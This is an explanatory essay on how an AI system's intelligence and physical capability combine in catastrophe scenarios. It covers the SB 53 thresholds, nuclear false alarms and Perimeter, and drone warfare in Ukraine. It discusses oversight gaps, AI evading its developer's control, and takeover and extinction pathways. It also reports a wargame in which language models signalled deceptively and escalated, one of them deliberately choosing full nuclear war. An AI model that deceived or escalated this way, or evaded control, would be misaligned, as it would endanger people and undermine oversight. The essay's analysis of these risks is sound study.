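# Intelligence and physical capability in AI catastrophe scenarios

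## Intelligence, physical capability and what counts as a catastrophe

The danger of an artificial intelligence (AI) system depends partly on its intelligence and partly on what it can physically do. Writing about AI catastrophe has mostly concentrated on intelligence, and tends to assume a system that outthinks the people around it. But a system of modest intelligence might also cause a catastrophe if it controlled powerful machines. How plausible this is depends a good deal on the definitions of "intelligence", "capability" and "catastrophe", because each term covers a wide range and an argument that holds at one end may fail at the other.

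### Thinking and acting

Cognitive ability, or intelligence, is how well a system perceives, predicts, plans and solves problems. It can vary widely between tasks, so a chess program can beat every human player but be unable to book a train ticket. A system of modest intelligence is well below a typical adult at general planning and understanding, though it may excel at one narrow task. Examples include the software that controls a lift, a car's cruise control or a welding robot.

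Physical capability is what a system can do to the material world through the machines it directs. It has at least five components. The most obvious is force, such as a forklift's ability to raise a load too heavy for any warehouse worker. Number matters because small effects add up. One electric heater makes no difference to a power grid, but a million heaters coming on in the same minute may. Speed includes reaction time as well as movement. An airbag controller triggers the airbag within a few hundredths of a second of a crash, before the driver can react. Range is the distance over which a machine can act. A container ship can cross an ocean, while a forklift stays in the yard. Endurance is how long a machine keeps working without outside help. A cordless drill stops when its battery runs flat, while a refrigerator may run for a decade, but only if somebody else keeps the electricity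 on.

A machine can be strong on one of these components and weak on the rest. A tower crane can exert enormous force, but it stands in one place and stops when the site loses power. Endurance is also the component that depends most on other people, as the refrigerator example shows.

Software can affect the physical world in three ways. It can have a machine of its own, as the program in a robot vacuum cleaner has wheels and a motor. It can be connected to equipment that exists for another purpose, such as the switches of a power grid or the boilers of an office block. Engineers call an arrangement in which software controls physical machinery a cyber-physical system. Software can also produce output that people follow, as when a driver turns where a navigation app directs. In this third case, a program can have physical effects without controlling any machinery, but only as long as people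 follow its output.

Control, the link between thinking and acting, is the set of actions that a system is able and permitted to carry out, whether or not it understands them. A program that operates a dam's gates can flood a valley even if it has no representation of the town below. A far more intelligent system that can only read the dam's instruments cannot open a gate unless it gets around the restriction or persuades somebody to open it. Designers can also build in a chokepoint, a step that no system can pass without separate approval or a physical key, however intelligent it is. At least one mathematical model tries to combine ability and control in a single formula for effective power.

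Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, approach the same relationship from the side of human oversight. They write the gap between the two as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

where C_AI(t) stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t, and C_control(t) for the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical safeguards to understand, monitor and interrupt what those systems do. Nobody has an agreed scale for either quantity, so the equation is shorthand and yields no number. A widening gap need not mean danger if the safeguards still have a margin, and a constant gap may already be unsafe. The equation does make one thing easy to see, which is that the gap can be large because oversight is poor and not only because the AI is brilliant. The paper accordingly allows that more limited systems can be hard to control when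 organisations deploy them at sufficient scale or connect them to consequential decisions.

### Levels of harm

Definitions of catastrophe differ by several orders of magnitude. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets one of the lower bars. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies). A California State Assembly bill analysis gives the same figures. The Act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

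Fifty people is roughly a coachload, and the count includes the seriously injured. The definition is narrower than the number suggests, however, because the incident must also be of a listed kind:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
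- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

Lawful activity of the federal government does not count, which appears to leave out a weapon that the US armed forces operate lawfully.

The comparison with murder and assault is awkward for machines because those crimes ordinarily require a state of mind. It is unclear how a court would treat a robot that killed sixty people because its cameras misread a crowd as open ground. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates hazards in which a model succeeds at something people do not want from hazards in which it fails at something they do want. The list in SB 53 mostly describes the first kind, but a system of modest intelligence in a powerful machine seems at least as likely to do harm by failing.

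Chin defines a catastrophic risk as one of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption to the global social and political order. That death toll is tens of thousands of times the Californian figure. A useful working definition between the two is harm on the scale of mass death or the breakdown of essential services, which may fall far short of killing everyone.

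Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three endpoints at the top of the scale. Human extinction means that no humans remain alive. A population that can no longer have children is not yet extinct on this definition, so anyone arguing from infertility to extinction has to show biologically how one leads to the other. Irreversible civilisational collapse means that people may survive but have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation. Recovery need not bring back present-day institutions or technology, so a collapse would not count as irreversible if people could rebuild a viable civilisation along quite different lines. Permanent human disempowerment means that humanity has permanently lost both its influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic way of regaining it.

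Disempowerment could happen without a disaster, as people gradually delegate decisions to AI, and they might remain alive and prosperous throughout. Physical capability is less directly relevant to disempowerment than to the other two endpoints, because a society can hand over its decisions to software that has no physical capability.

A catastrophe can fall far short of any of these endpoints, so evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe is only weak evidence that it could bring about one of them. Sienicki and Sienicki set out an illustrative sequence that runs from an AI-related hazard to real-world effects, large-scale spread, the failure of intervention, civilisation-scale catastrophe, and finally the failure of preservation or recovery. Each step needs its own argument. A machine that can destroy a city has met the first few conditions but may be far from meeting the last. The later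 steps are the hard ones for extinction, because people live far apart in very different circumstances and some could adapt even after severe disruption.

### What a training threshold leaves out

SB 53 applies only to developers of "frontier models", so it leaves out other things that could cause harm on the scale it defines. A frontier model must be a foundation model, meaning it has broad training data, general outputs and a wide range of possible tasks. Its training must also have taken more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful outputs. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

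A loaded driverless mining truck can weigh several hundred tonnes and, in the wrong place, could kill a great many people. If its software only recognises rock, road and people, SB 53 would not apply to the truck, although the ordinary law on vehicles, machinery and products might. The act defines an "artificial intelligence model" broadly, by outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments", and the truck's software easily meets that definition. But the software is not a foundation model, and its training almost certainly took far fewer operations than the act's threshold of 10²⁶.

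There are sensible reasons to base the threshold on a count of operations. The act directs California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple the test is to apply and whether outsiders can verify the result. A count of operations does reasonably well on advance knowledge and simplicity. A machine's weight, speed and range are also easy to verify, but the developer of a general model may not know during training what machinery a customer will later connect to it. The legislature also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. It acknowledged in its findings that foundation models developed by such companies, or behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation,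 but this finding concerns foundation models and doesn't address the physical capability of machines.

Evidence about cognitive capability has since raised doubts about the threshold as well. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which includes data on how the company trains its Claude models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records. Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, the figure includes reinforcement learning, so it is comparable with the Californian one.

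Vladimir Nesov replied to that post that, because the statement says "most" rather than "all", it is consistent with the largest Claude models having used more than 10²⁶ operations. If they did, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53. But the act requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a frontier model, so a record-setting model below that threshold would not trigger the requirement.

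Kaplan's data also suggest that no single measurement of training closely predicts ability. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Training computation is therefore at best a rough proxy for intelligence, and it provides no information about physical capabilities such as force, number or range.

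California may extend its AI safety rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, before signing the narrower SB 53, which did not cover the first hacks by rogue AI, according to a September report (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). On 18 November, Newsom released recommendations that include baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing, a state power to order the immediate shutdown of a model, and caps on the use of AI to design its own successors (Random Lengths News, 2026, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*). An emergency shutdown could matter a great deal for a model running machinery. The other proposals focus more on how companies build and test models than on what those models are connected to.

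Researchers were classifying AI catastrophes without any such floor well before these laws. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, argued that different types of catastrophe dominate at each level of an AI's intelligence, and that each stage of development needs its own approach to safety. Chin summarises the scheme as having two dimensions. One is the level of the AI, which may be narrow (able to do a limited range of tasks), young or mature. The other is the agency behind the catastrophe, which may be human, the AI's own, a product of the relationship between an AI and humans, spread across many agents, or absent. A catastrophe caused by a malfunction that nobody intended would seem to belong under both "narrow" and "no agency".

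The classification is now mainly of historical interest. It established narrow systems as a possible cause of catastrophe, but it gives little indication of how likely they are to cause one. Chin finds the choice of categories in this literature fairly subjective in general. Some writers have gone further than Turchin and Denkenberger. Chin cites one work that argued resources should go first to the risks of "peripheral systems and savant software" rather than to hypothetical superintelligence.

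### Doing the harm and lasting without people

Any claim that a particular AI system could cause a catastrophe raises two questions that writers often merge. The first is whether the system could do the harm, given its intelligence, machines and available actions. The second is whether it could keep running after the people who maintain it were gone.

The ability to cause a catastrophe is separate from the ability to keep running without people. A missile can kill people despite working for less than an hour, while a solar-powered weather station might run untended for years without hurting anybody. Even to cause human extinction, an AI system might not need to last, since it could in principle set off a process that killed everyone and then fail along with the power supply. It would need to last if the harm took a long time to complete, e.g. if machines had to find scattered survivors over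 many years. A system that plans ahead and has goals that require it to keep operating would also have a reason to keep its maintainers alive until it could do without them. The extreme case is self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems with enough machinery to maintain and copy themselves indefinitely if every human died.

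## Automated nuclear warning and launch systems

Nuclear warning and launch systems connect very simple decision rules to the most destructive weapons in existence. A warning computer compares signals from satellites and radars with stored patterns and displays a count of missiles. It does only this and has no understanding of war, politics or cities, so its intelligence is modest at most. It could cause a catastrophe while people were still maintaining it.

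Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Nature Food* that more than five billion people could die after a large war between the United States and Russia. Most would starve, because soot from burning cities would dim the sun and ruin harvests for years. The main uncertainty is how much soot the fires would lift into the stratosphere, which nobody can test. The estimate also assumes that international trade in food stops. But even if the soot figure is far too high, the explosions alone would probably kill hundreds of millions. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) defined a global catastrophe as at least one million deaths across several regions, and judged that AI combined with nuclear weapons was much more likely than autonomous weapons to cause one. Some argue separately that a nuclear war, however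 large, would not kill everyone.

### From sensor to launch order

In the United States around 1980, infrared satellites detected the hot plumes of rising missiles, and radars tracked missiles in flight. Their signals went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, where computers combined them and sent a missile count to three other command centres: one in the Pentagon, its alternate in Maryland, and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Those centres also received signals directly from some of the sensors, so a duty officer could compare NORAD's count with the raw signals.

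A series of telephone conferences followed, which the arms control researcher Pavel Podvig describes in a reconstruction of the 1980 alarms (*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, 2023). The lowest level, a Missile Display Conference, took place 1,500 to 2,000 times a year, and fewer than 100 of those events looked potentially threatening to North America. A Threat Assessment Conference brought in people as senior as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and triggered protective steps, such as launching airborne command posts. Only a Missile Attack Conference would have brought in the president, and nobody had ever called one. SAC's duty officer could send bomber crews to their aircraft without waiting for a conference.

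Satellites gave the United States 25 to 30 minutes' warning of missiles from the Soviet Union, but the warning for missiles from submarines near the coast was three to seven minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

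The Soviet chain had an additional stage, the "preliminary command". *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes how an alarm passed up through the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces to the General Staff, whose duty officer would connect the political and military leaders. They could then send the preliminary command, which did not launch anything but made the weapons physically able to carry out a launch order. The weapons could not do so in peacetime, so the command was a chokepoint in the strict sense. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and only after that could the leaders decide whether to order a launch.

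Soviet planners could wait because they expected to lose most of their missiles and retaliate with the rest. Podvig cites a document based on the assumptions that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon phoned Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, to report a submarine-launched missile off the coast of Oregon. It was a false alarm. Odom told Brzezinski that the call had made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

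On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed a much larger attack, of 1,400 missiles by the National Security Archive's count. Test software that simulated a Soviet attack had got into the live warning display. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the incident to Carter in a secret report, which Odom (1979) passed on to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm*. Within sixty seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed anomalies. The satellites were working normally but showed no launches, and the radars had detected nothing, although the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. A Threat Assessment Conference dismissed the warning in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance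 of the test data to NORAD's assessment that there was no attack.

Investigators never established exactly how the test data crossed over. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that they could not reproduce the failure, and left open whether a person, the computer or both were at fault. Accounts also differ on how far the alert went. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, wrote that US bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown reported to Carter that nobody had ordered any increase in the alert of nuclear forces. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, but his report was secret and written within days, so it probably deserves more weight than Kimball's account.

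The alarms of 1980 came from a failed chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD's computers sent the other centres a constant stream of messages giving the number of incoming missiles, partly as a check that the lines were working. The number was normally zero. The faulty circuit began to write 2s in place of some of the zeros. On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the alternate centre in Maryland showed 9,000, and nobody took any action. (Stray 2s do not explain a 9,000, as Podvig's 2023 reconstruction points out.)

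The alarm on 3 June lasted much longer. At about 2.25 am, SAC's display showed two submarine missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200. About two minutes after the first false reading, SAC's duty controller ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. NORAD's own display, which got its data by a different route, stayed clear, and NORAD signalled "all clear" about three minutes into the incident. But new false counts kept appearing elsewhere. SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles, and a later display showed 220 that had supposedly already landed. The Pentagon's duty officer called a conference after 14 minutes and raised it to a Threat Assessment Conference ten minutes later, when the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first reading, and SAC's alert ended a minute later.

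On 6 June the fault came back while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, and crews started their engines again. NORAD judged the warning false in under four minutes, but SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert.

Accounts differ on how well the people performed. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that the duty officers had suspected a false alarm from the beginning because the same boards showed no signals from the sensors. Podvig asks why, in that case, anyone called the conferences, and concludes that "having a human in the loop does not really guarantee anything". On this reading, the officers had the right answer within minutes but spent half an hour following a checklist that didn't cover what to do when they distrusted a display. GAO, Congress's audit office, testified in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably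 close to premature reactions". Fixing the chip problem and the test procedures cost more than $16 million.

Historians have had trouble dating the best-known story from these months. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 incoming missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to November 1979, while Kimball dates them to June 1980. The figure of 2,200 seems closer to the June displays, which showed 2,020 land-based and 200 submarine-launched missiles, than to the 1,400 missiles shown in November.

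### The Soviet false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer that processed satellite data reported a missile launch from the United States, and a few minutes later it reported four more. The alarm went automatically to the command centre above. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, had his crew check the equipment and software, and they found no fault. But the satellite's visual picture showed no missiles, and Petrov reported that the alarm was false. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001) write in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* that he decided in under five minutes and that his decision was largely a guess. A commission later found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

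Petrov relied mostly on background knowledge rather than the data. A surprise attack seemed unlikely even in a tense year, and he expected an American first strike to use hundreds of missiles. The satellite system was also new and had given false alarms before. He told his superiors firmly that there was no attack, then waited about fifteen minutes to see whether anything would land. In a later interview in the Sun Journal, he admitted he had been "not even close to 100 percent" sure.

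Podvig argues that the common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war is exaggerated, because several higher command centres still had to assess the alarm and would probably have recognised it as false. If they had all failed, the most drastic step the leadership could have taken was to issue the preliminary command, and everyone would then have waited for explosions that would not have come. If Podvig is right, the design of the Soviet launch procedure protected the country more that night than Petrov's judgement did.

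### Perimeter

Perimeter is the closest any country is known to have come to an automatic launch system. The Soviet Union developed it in the 1980s in case an American strike killed the leadership and cut the links to the missile forces. Its main components were command rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the missile silos, bypassing the normal chain of command. According to Podvig, its use requires that the leaders have already sent the preliminary command, that sensors confirm nuclear explosions, and that a reserve command post establish that it has lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central post.

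The dispute is over what happens once all three conditions hold. Under the arrangement popularly known as the Dead Hand, the reserve post would issue the launch order automatically, perhaps without any person involved. Soviet documents show that officials discussed such a mode in the 1980s. They considered switching it on during a period of threat and telling the adversary it was on, presumably to discourage a strike on the leadership. According to Podvig, the same documents show that the idea lacked support among the leaders and that the system never operated this way. It is unknown how much freedom the officers at the reserve post had.

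David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system, reached much the same view from interviews. "It wasn't fully automatic", Hoffman said in ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*. Once the system's conditions were met, a few officers in a deep bunker would still have had to launch the rockets. Some people think the officers would have stopped to deliberate, and others think they would have launched without deliberating because they were drilled to obey. Nobody can settle this from documents, because the situation never arose. The United States also had emergency command rockets, but using them required an active human decision, and The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* finds no automatic trigger in the American system.

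Perimeter may have made a mistaken launch less likely. According to Hoffman, its purpose was to take pressure off ageing leaders. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow in any case has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. This benefit depends on the preliminary command and the test for explosions working properly, and outsiders cannot check either.

### Could a modest system start a nuclear war?

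The false alarms show how little intelligence such a disaster would need. A worn-out chip that wrote 2 instead of 0 made it look as though an all-out attack was under way, and bomber crews started their engines. Thousands of warheads already provided the physical capability. The computers could change the number on a screen, but they could not launch missiles because no circuit connected the screen to them. If such a circuit had existed and had been set to launch on SAC's display alone, an error that lasted six seconds on 28 May 1980 would have been enough to trigger a launch.

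Modest systems could cause this kind of catastrophe only if people gave them full control over launching nuclear weapons, which, as far as anyone knows, has never happened. No state has confirmed building a fully automatic launch system, and the Soviet leadership appears to have rejected one. People intervened in every alarm described here.

The record of human intervention is less comforting than it looks, though, because it is short and none of the alarms described here came during an open confrontation between the superpowers. False warnings did occur during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, but they remained almost unknown for many years. The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, thinks the alarms of 1979 and 1980 might have gone worse during serious political tension, or if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test. Individual operators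 also differ. In the mid-1970s a malfunction ordered about thirty Soviet missile command centres to go on combat alert. Operators at all but one recognised the mistake, and those at the remaining centre put their unit on alert. The order could not launch anything, but the incident is a rare direct measurement of how often people obey a faulty machine.

Short decision times weaken the human check further. On 3 June 1980 the Pentagon took 32 minutes to close the incident, longer than the warning the satellites would have given of a real attack. The officers had rejected the data much earlier, but a president with three to seven minutes to decide could not have investigated and would have had to rely on what others reported from their screens. In the late 1970s the United States added an option to launch while under attack to its war plans. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, thought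 this weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation. Russia's published doctrine has moved in the same direction. Since 2020 it has allowed nuclear use on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way, and in 2024 Russia extended this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects the wording is partly meant to keep adversaries guessing.

The more realistic danger from a modestly capable system is therefore that people follow its output. A person does take part in the decision, but may have only a number and a checklist to base it on.

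### Would a more intelligent machine be safer?

Whether a more intelligent machine would help depends on which part of the chain it took over. A rule that ignored any missile count without a matching sensor signal would have stopped the alarms of June 1980 without any added intelligence, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued new procedures along those lines that month. The 1983 alarm, however, came from an error in processing satellite data, and Petrov rejected it using general knowledge of how a war would start. A system with similar knowledge might well have done the same. Podvig sees a drawback, though. In 1980 a telephone call to NORAD could establish that the numbers were wrong, but if the screen displays a sophisticated AI's assessment, the people at the other end of the line may not know how it reached its conclusion either.

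Deciding whether to use nuclear weapons is a separate task from detecting an attack, and there is some experimental evidence on how language models approach it. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. None of the three is still its maker's strongest model. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war, and the models saw them only as verbal descriptions. With a small probability, the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one and told only the side that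 had chosen it.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical threshold | Strategic threat | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The table gives the share of games in which each model reached at least each level. In 95% of games both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and demonstrations, which do not involve using a weapon. The tactical threshold marks the first battlefield use of nuclear weapons. Because the count for that threshold includes everything above it, it may include games where a model went straight to a strategic threat, and so may somewhat overstate actual use. Each model took part only 14 times, counting both sides of the match against itself, and the last column represents three cases in all. In one, Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear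 war by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme nuclear action, which a simulated accident escalated to full nuclear war.

Those two accidents are relevant to nuclear warning systems. A random error produced total war because a capable player had already escalated most of the way there, and the same error in a calm week would have had much less effect. GPT-5.2 also escalated more under time pressure, crossing the tactical threshold in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so their effect can't be fully separated from that of the story. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side made a nuclear move, the other backed down only 25% of the time.

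The models were playing characters in a written crisis, including a leader inclined to take risks, and none had to judge whether a warning was genuine. These figures therefore do not measure the chance that an AI in a real command post would start a war. The study had no human players for comparison, but Payne cites earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues that found language models more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) has since extended this kind of testing to proliferation and arms control.

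The games undermine the idea that restraint comes with intelligence. The models reasoned about deception, reputation and their own biases, and often used that reasoning to escalate. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a strategic strike, but then predicted that GPT-5.2 would only make a threat, and lost to a nuclear attack. Unlike Gemini, Petrov acted on his doubt, though he had far less analysis to go on.

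### Human control as policy

Governments have mostly responded by promising to keep people in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, said that AI should not be "in the loop" on how and when to use them. In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision, the first time the two countries had done so jointly. The statement is a political commitment that does not provide for inspections or define human control.

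The statement also covers only the final decision to launch. A president who approved a launch because of a false warning would still have kept human control as the statement means it. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 all began earlier, in the software and circuits that supply the warning information. Proposals from 2026 are somewhat broader. In May, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) called for independent review, audit logs and tests of how people behave when using the equipment in high-risk uses of AI, including military decision support and "nuclear-adjacent systems". These remain recommendations. Checking compliance between rival states would be hard, because inspectors can count missiles but would need access to some of a country's most secret software to find out what a warning computer can trigger.

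## Armed drone swarms

Armed drones spread force over millions of machines, most of which can kill at most a handful of people each. Their combined force is far smaller than that of a nuclear arsenal, which is concentrated in a few thousand weapons. A drone's software needs to perceive only a few things, so its intelligence is modest, and nearly all the danger comes from the number of drones. Strictly speaking, a swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, which few drones in today's wars do, but people often use the word for any large group of drones.

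### What a drone has to work out for itself

An attack drone has to reach an area, recognise a target there and strike it. To reach the area, it has to hold a course and avoid obstacles. To recognise a target, its software matches a camera image to a category it has learned, such as "vehicle" or "person". The decision to strike can be a single rule to attack whatever matches the category well enough. A machine can follow that rule without any representation of what a war is or what happens to the people it strikes.

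People do everything else. They decide whether to fight, how many drones to use, where to send them and what to look for. They also build, charge, repair and transport the drones. If a drone has a pilot, the pilot also does the recognising and deciding, by watching video from its camera.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the work an armed drone must do on its own is easier than driving a car. He told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that a car's software has to be right almost every time, but an attacker might accept a weapon that works half the time.

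A drone that kills indiscriminately can be much less intelligent than one that follows the laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, use force only where it is necessary, and keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain. Russell discussed these duties in evidence to the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Developers already test AI systems for something like the ability to distinguish soldiers from civilians, although recognition software can fail in strange ways. For example, researchers have marked a plastic turtle so that an algorithm classified it as a rifle. Necessity and proportionality depend on the whole military situation, and Russell doubted that anyone could design a machine to judge them reliably, or a laboratory test to check whether it did.

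Definitions of an autonomous weapon also differ in how much intelligence they require. The United Nations and the United States use the term for weapons that can locate, select and engage human targets without human intervention. Britain reserved it for machines "capable of accepting higher-level intent". The British definition excluded any system without that capability, however many people it killed, and Russell complained that Britain had given up only weapons that might never exist.

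### Production and casualties in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best evidence of what small armed drones do in large numbers. Most are FPV ("first-person view") drones, which a pilot steers into the target through an onboard camera. Denis Manturov, Russia's first deputy prime minister, said that Russian manufacturers can make more than 15,000 of them a day, about as many as they made in a month in 2023 (Világgazdaság, *Rémületes hírt közölt Oroszország*, 2026). That is about 5.5 million a year. Ukraine's defence ministry expects Russia to make even more, over 7 million FPV drones in 2026, and Ukraine plans to make over 7 million drones of its own (Portal Obronny, *Bezzałogowy wyścig zbrojeń. Rosja planuje wyprodukować 7 mln dronów*, 2026). These figures come from governments at war, which have reasons to impress or alarm, but they agree that each side can make several million drones a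 year.

Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau, an intelligence agency, estimated in January 2026 that drones cause 70 to 80% of deaths and injuries on both sides of the war in Ukraine (Dagens' *Report states that one kind of weapon is responsible for 3 in 4 casualties in Ukraine*). The Ukrainian General Staff reported a similar share in September 2026, when it said 46,230 Russian soldiers were killed or badly wounded, 32,739 of them (71%) by drones. Drones killed or wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers from January to late October, according to Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026). Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, gave a higher figure of 95%, but for strikes rather than casualties (Thomas, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, 2026).

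The Ukrainian total may be too high. Units record each hit on video and a government technology body verifies it, but units exchange points from confirmed hits for equipment, so they have a reason to claim as many as they can. The Latvian estimate supports the share attributed to drones but is not evidence about the total.

Comparing production with casualties gives a rough idea of how often drones succeed. At 7 million a year, Ukraine would have made about 5.8 million drones in ten months, or roughly 19 for every Russian soldier its drones killed or badly wounded. The true ratio could be quite different, because some drones only scout, others attack vehicles, and actual production may differ from the plan, but most drones evidently do not hit a person.

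These losses have not been decisive either. Drones have made tanks rare near the front and movement dangerous for up to 20 kilometres, but the Latvian agency thinks they make a strategic breakthrough by either side less likely.

### How autonomous the drones are

As of October 2025, people still controlled most of the drones in Ukraine remotely, and the drones didn't really cooperate, Paul Scharre told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Scharre is a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that fully autonomous military robots were not yet in wide use in combat. In 2026, activists campaigning against such weapons said that armed drones able to strike targets independently were present in conflict zones in a few instances but had not been widely rolled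 out (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Their statement that rollout was limited carries some weight because they have reason to stress how far autonomy has spread.

Russia's staffing also suggests that its drones still depend on human operators. Its drone force had about 101,000 soldiers in 2026 and planned to reach 165,500 by the end of the year, and it cut operator training from three months to two to meet that target. Russia would have little need to rush so many operators through training if its drones found their own targets. In April 2026, Ukraine announced that it had captured a Russian position using only ground robots and drones, without infantry, but this does not show that the machines chose what to attack.

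It is hard to establish whether a particular drone attacked autonomously, because an autonomous attack would look much the same to an observer on the ground as a remotely controlled one. Maas and colleagues recount that a UN report suggested a Turkish-made drone, the Kargu-2, had autonomously attacked retreating soldiers in Libya. Turkey's ambassador later denied that the drone had ever been autonomous, and Russell responded with archived advertisements that offered autonomous operation. Some drones in Ukraine are also capable of full autonomy in principle, but it is difficult to find out whether anyone has used them that way.

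### Russell's argument from numbers

Russell's best-known warning about autonomous weapons is *Slaughterbots*, a film of about eight minutes from November 2017. A fictional executive presents a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and kills, and unknown attackers then use such drones against politicians and students. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, funded the film. Russell had heard a senior US defence official dismiss the subject by saying that autonomous weapons would not take over the world, and he wanted to show that he was worried about a different danger.

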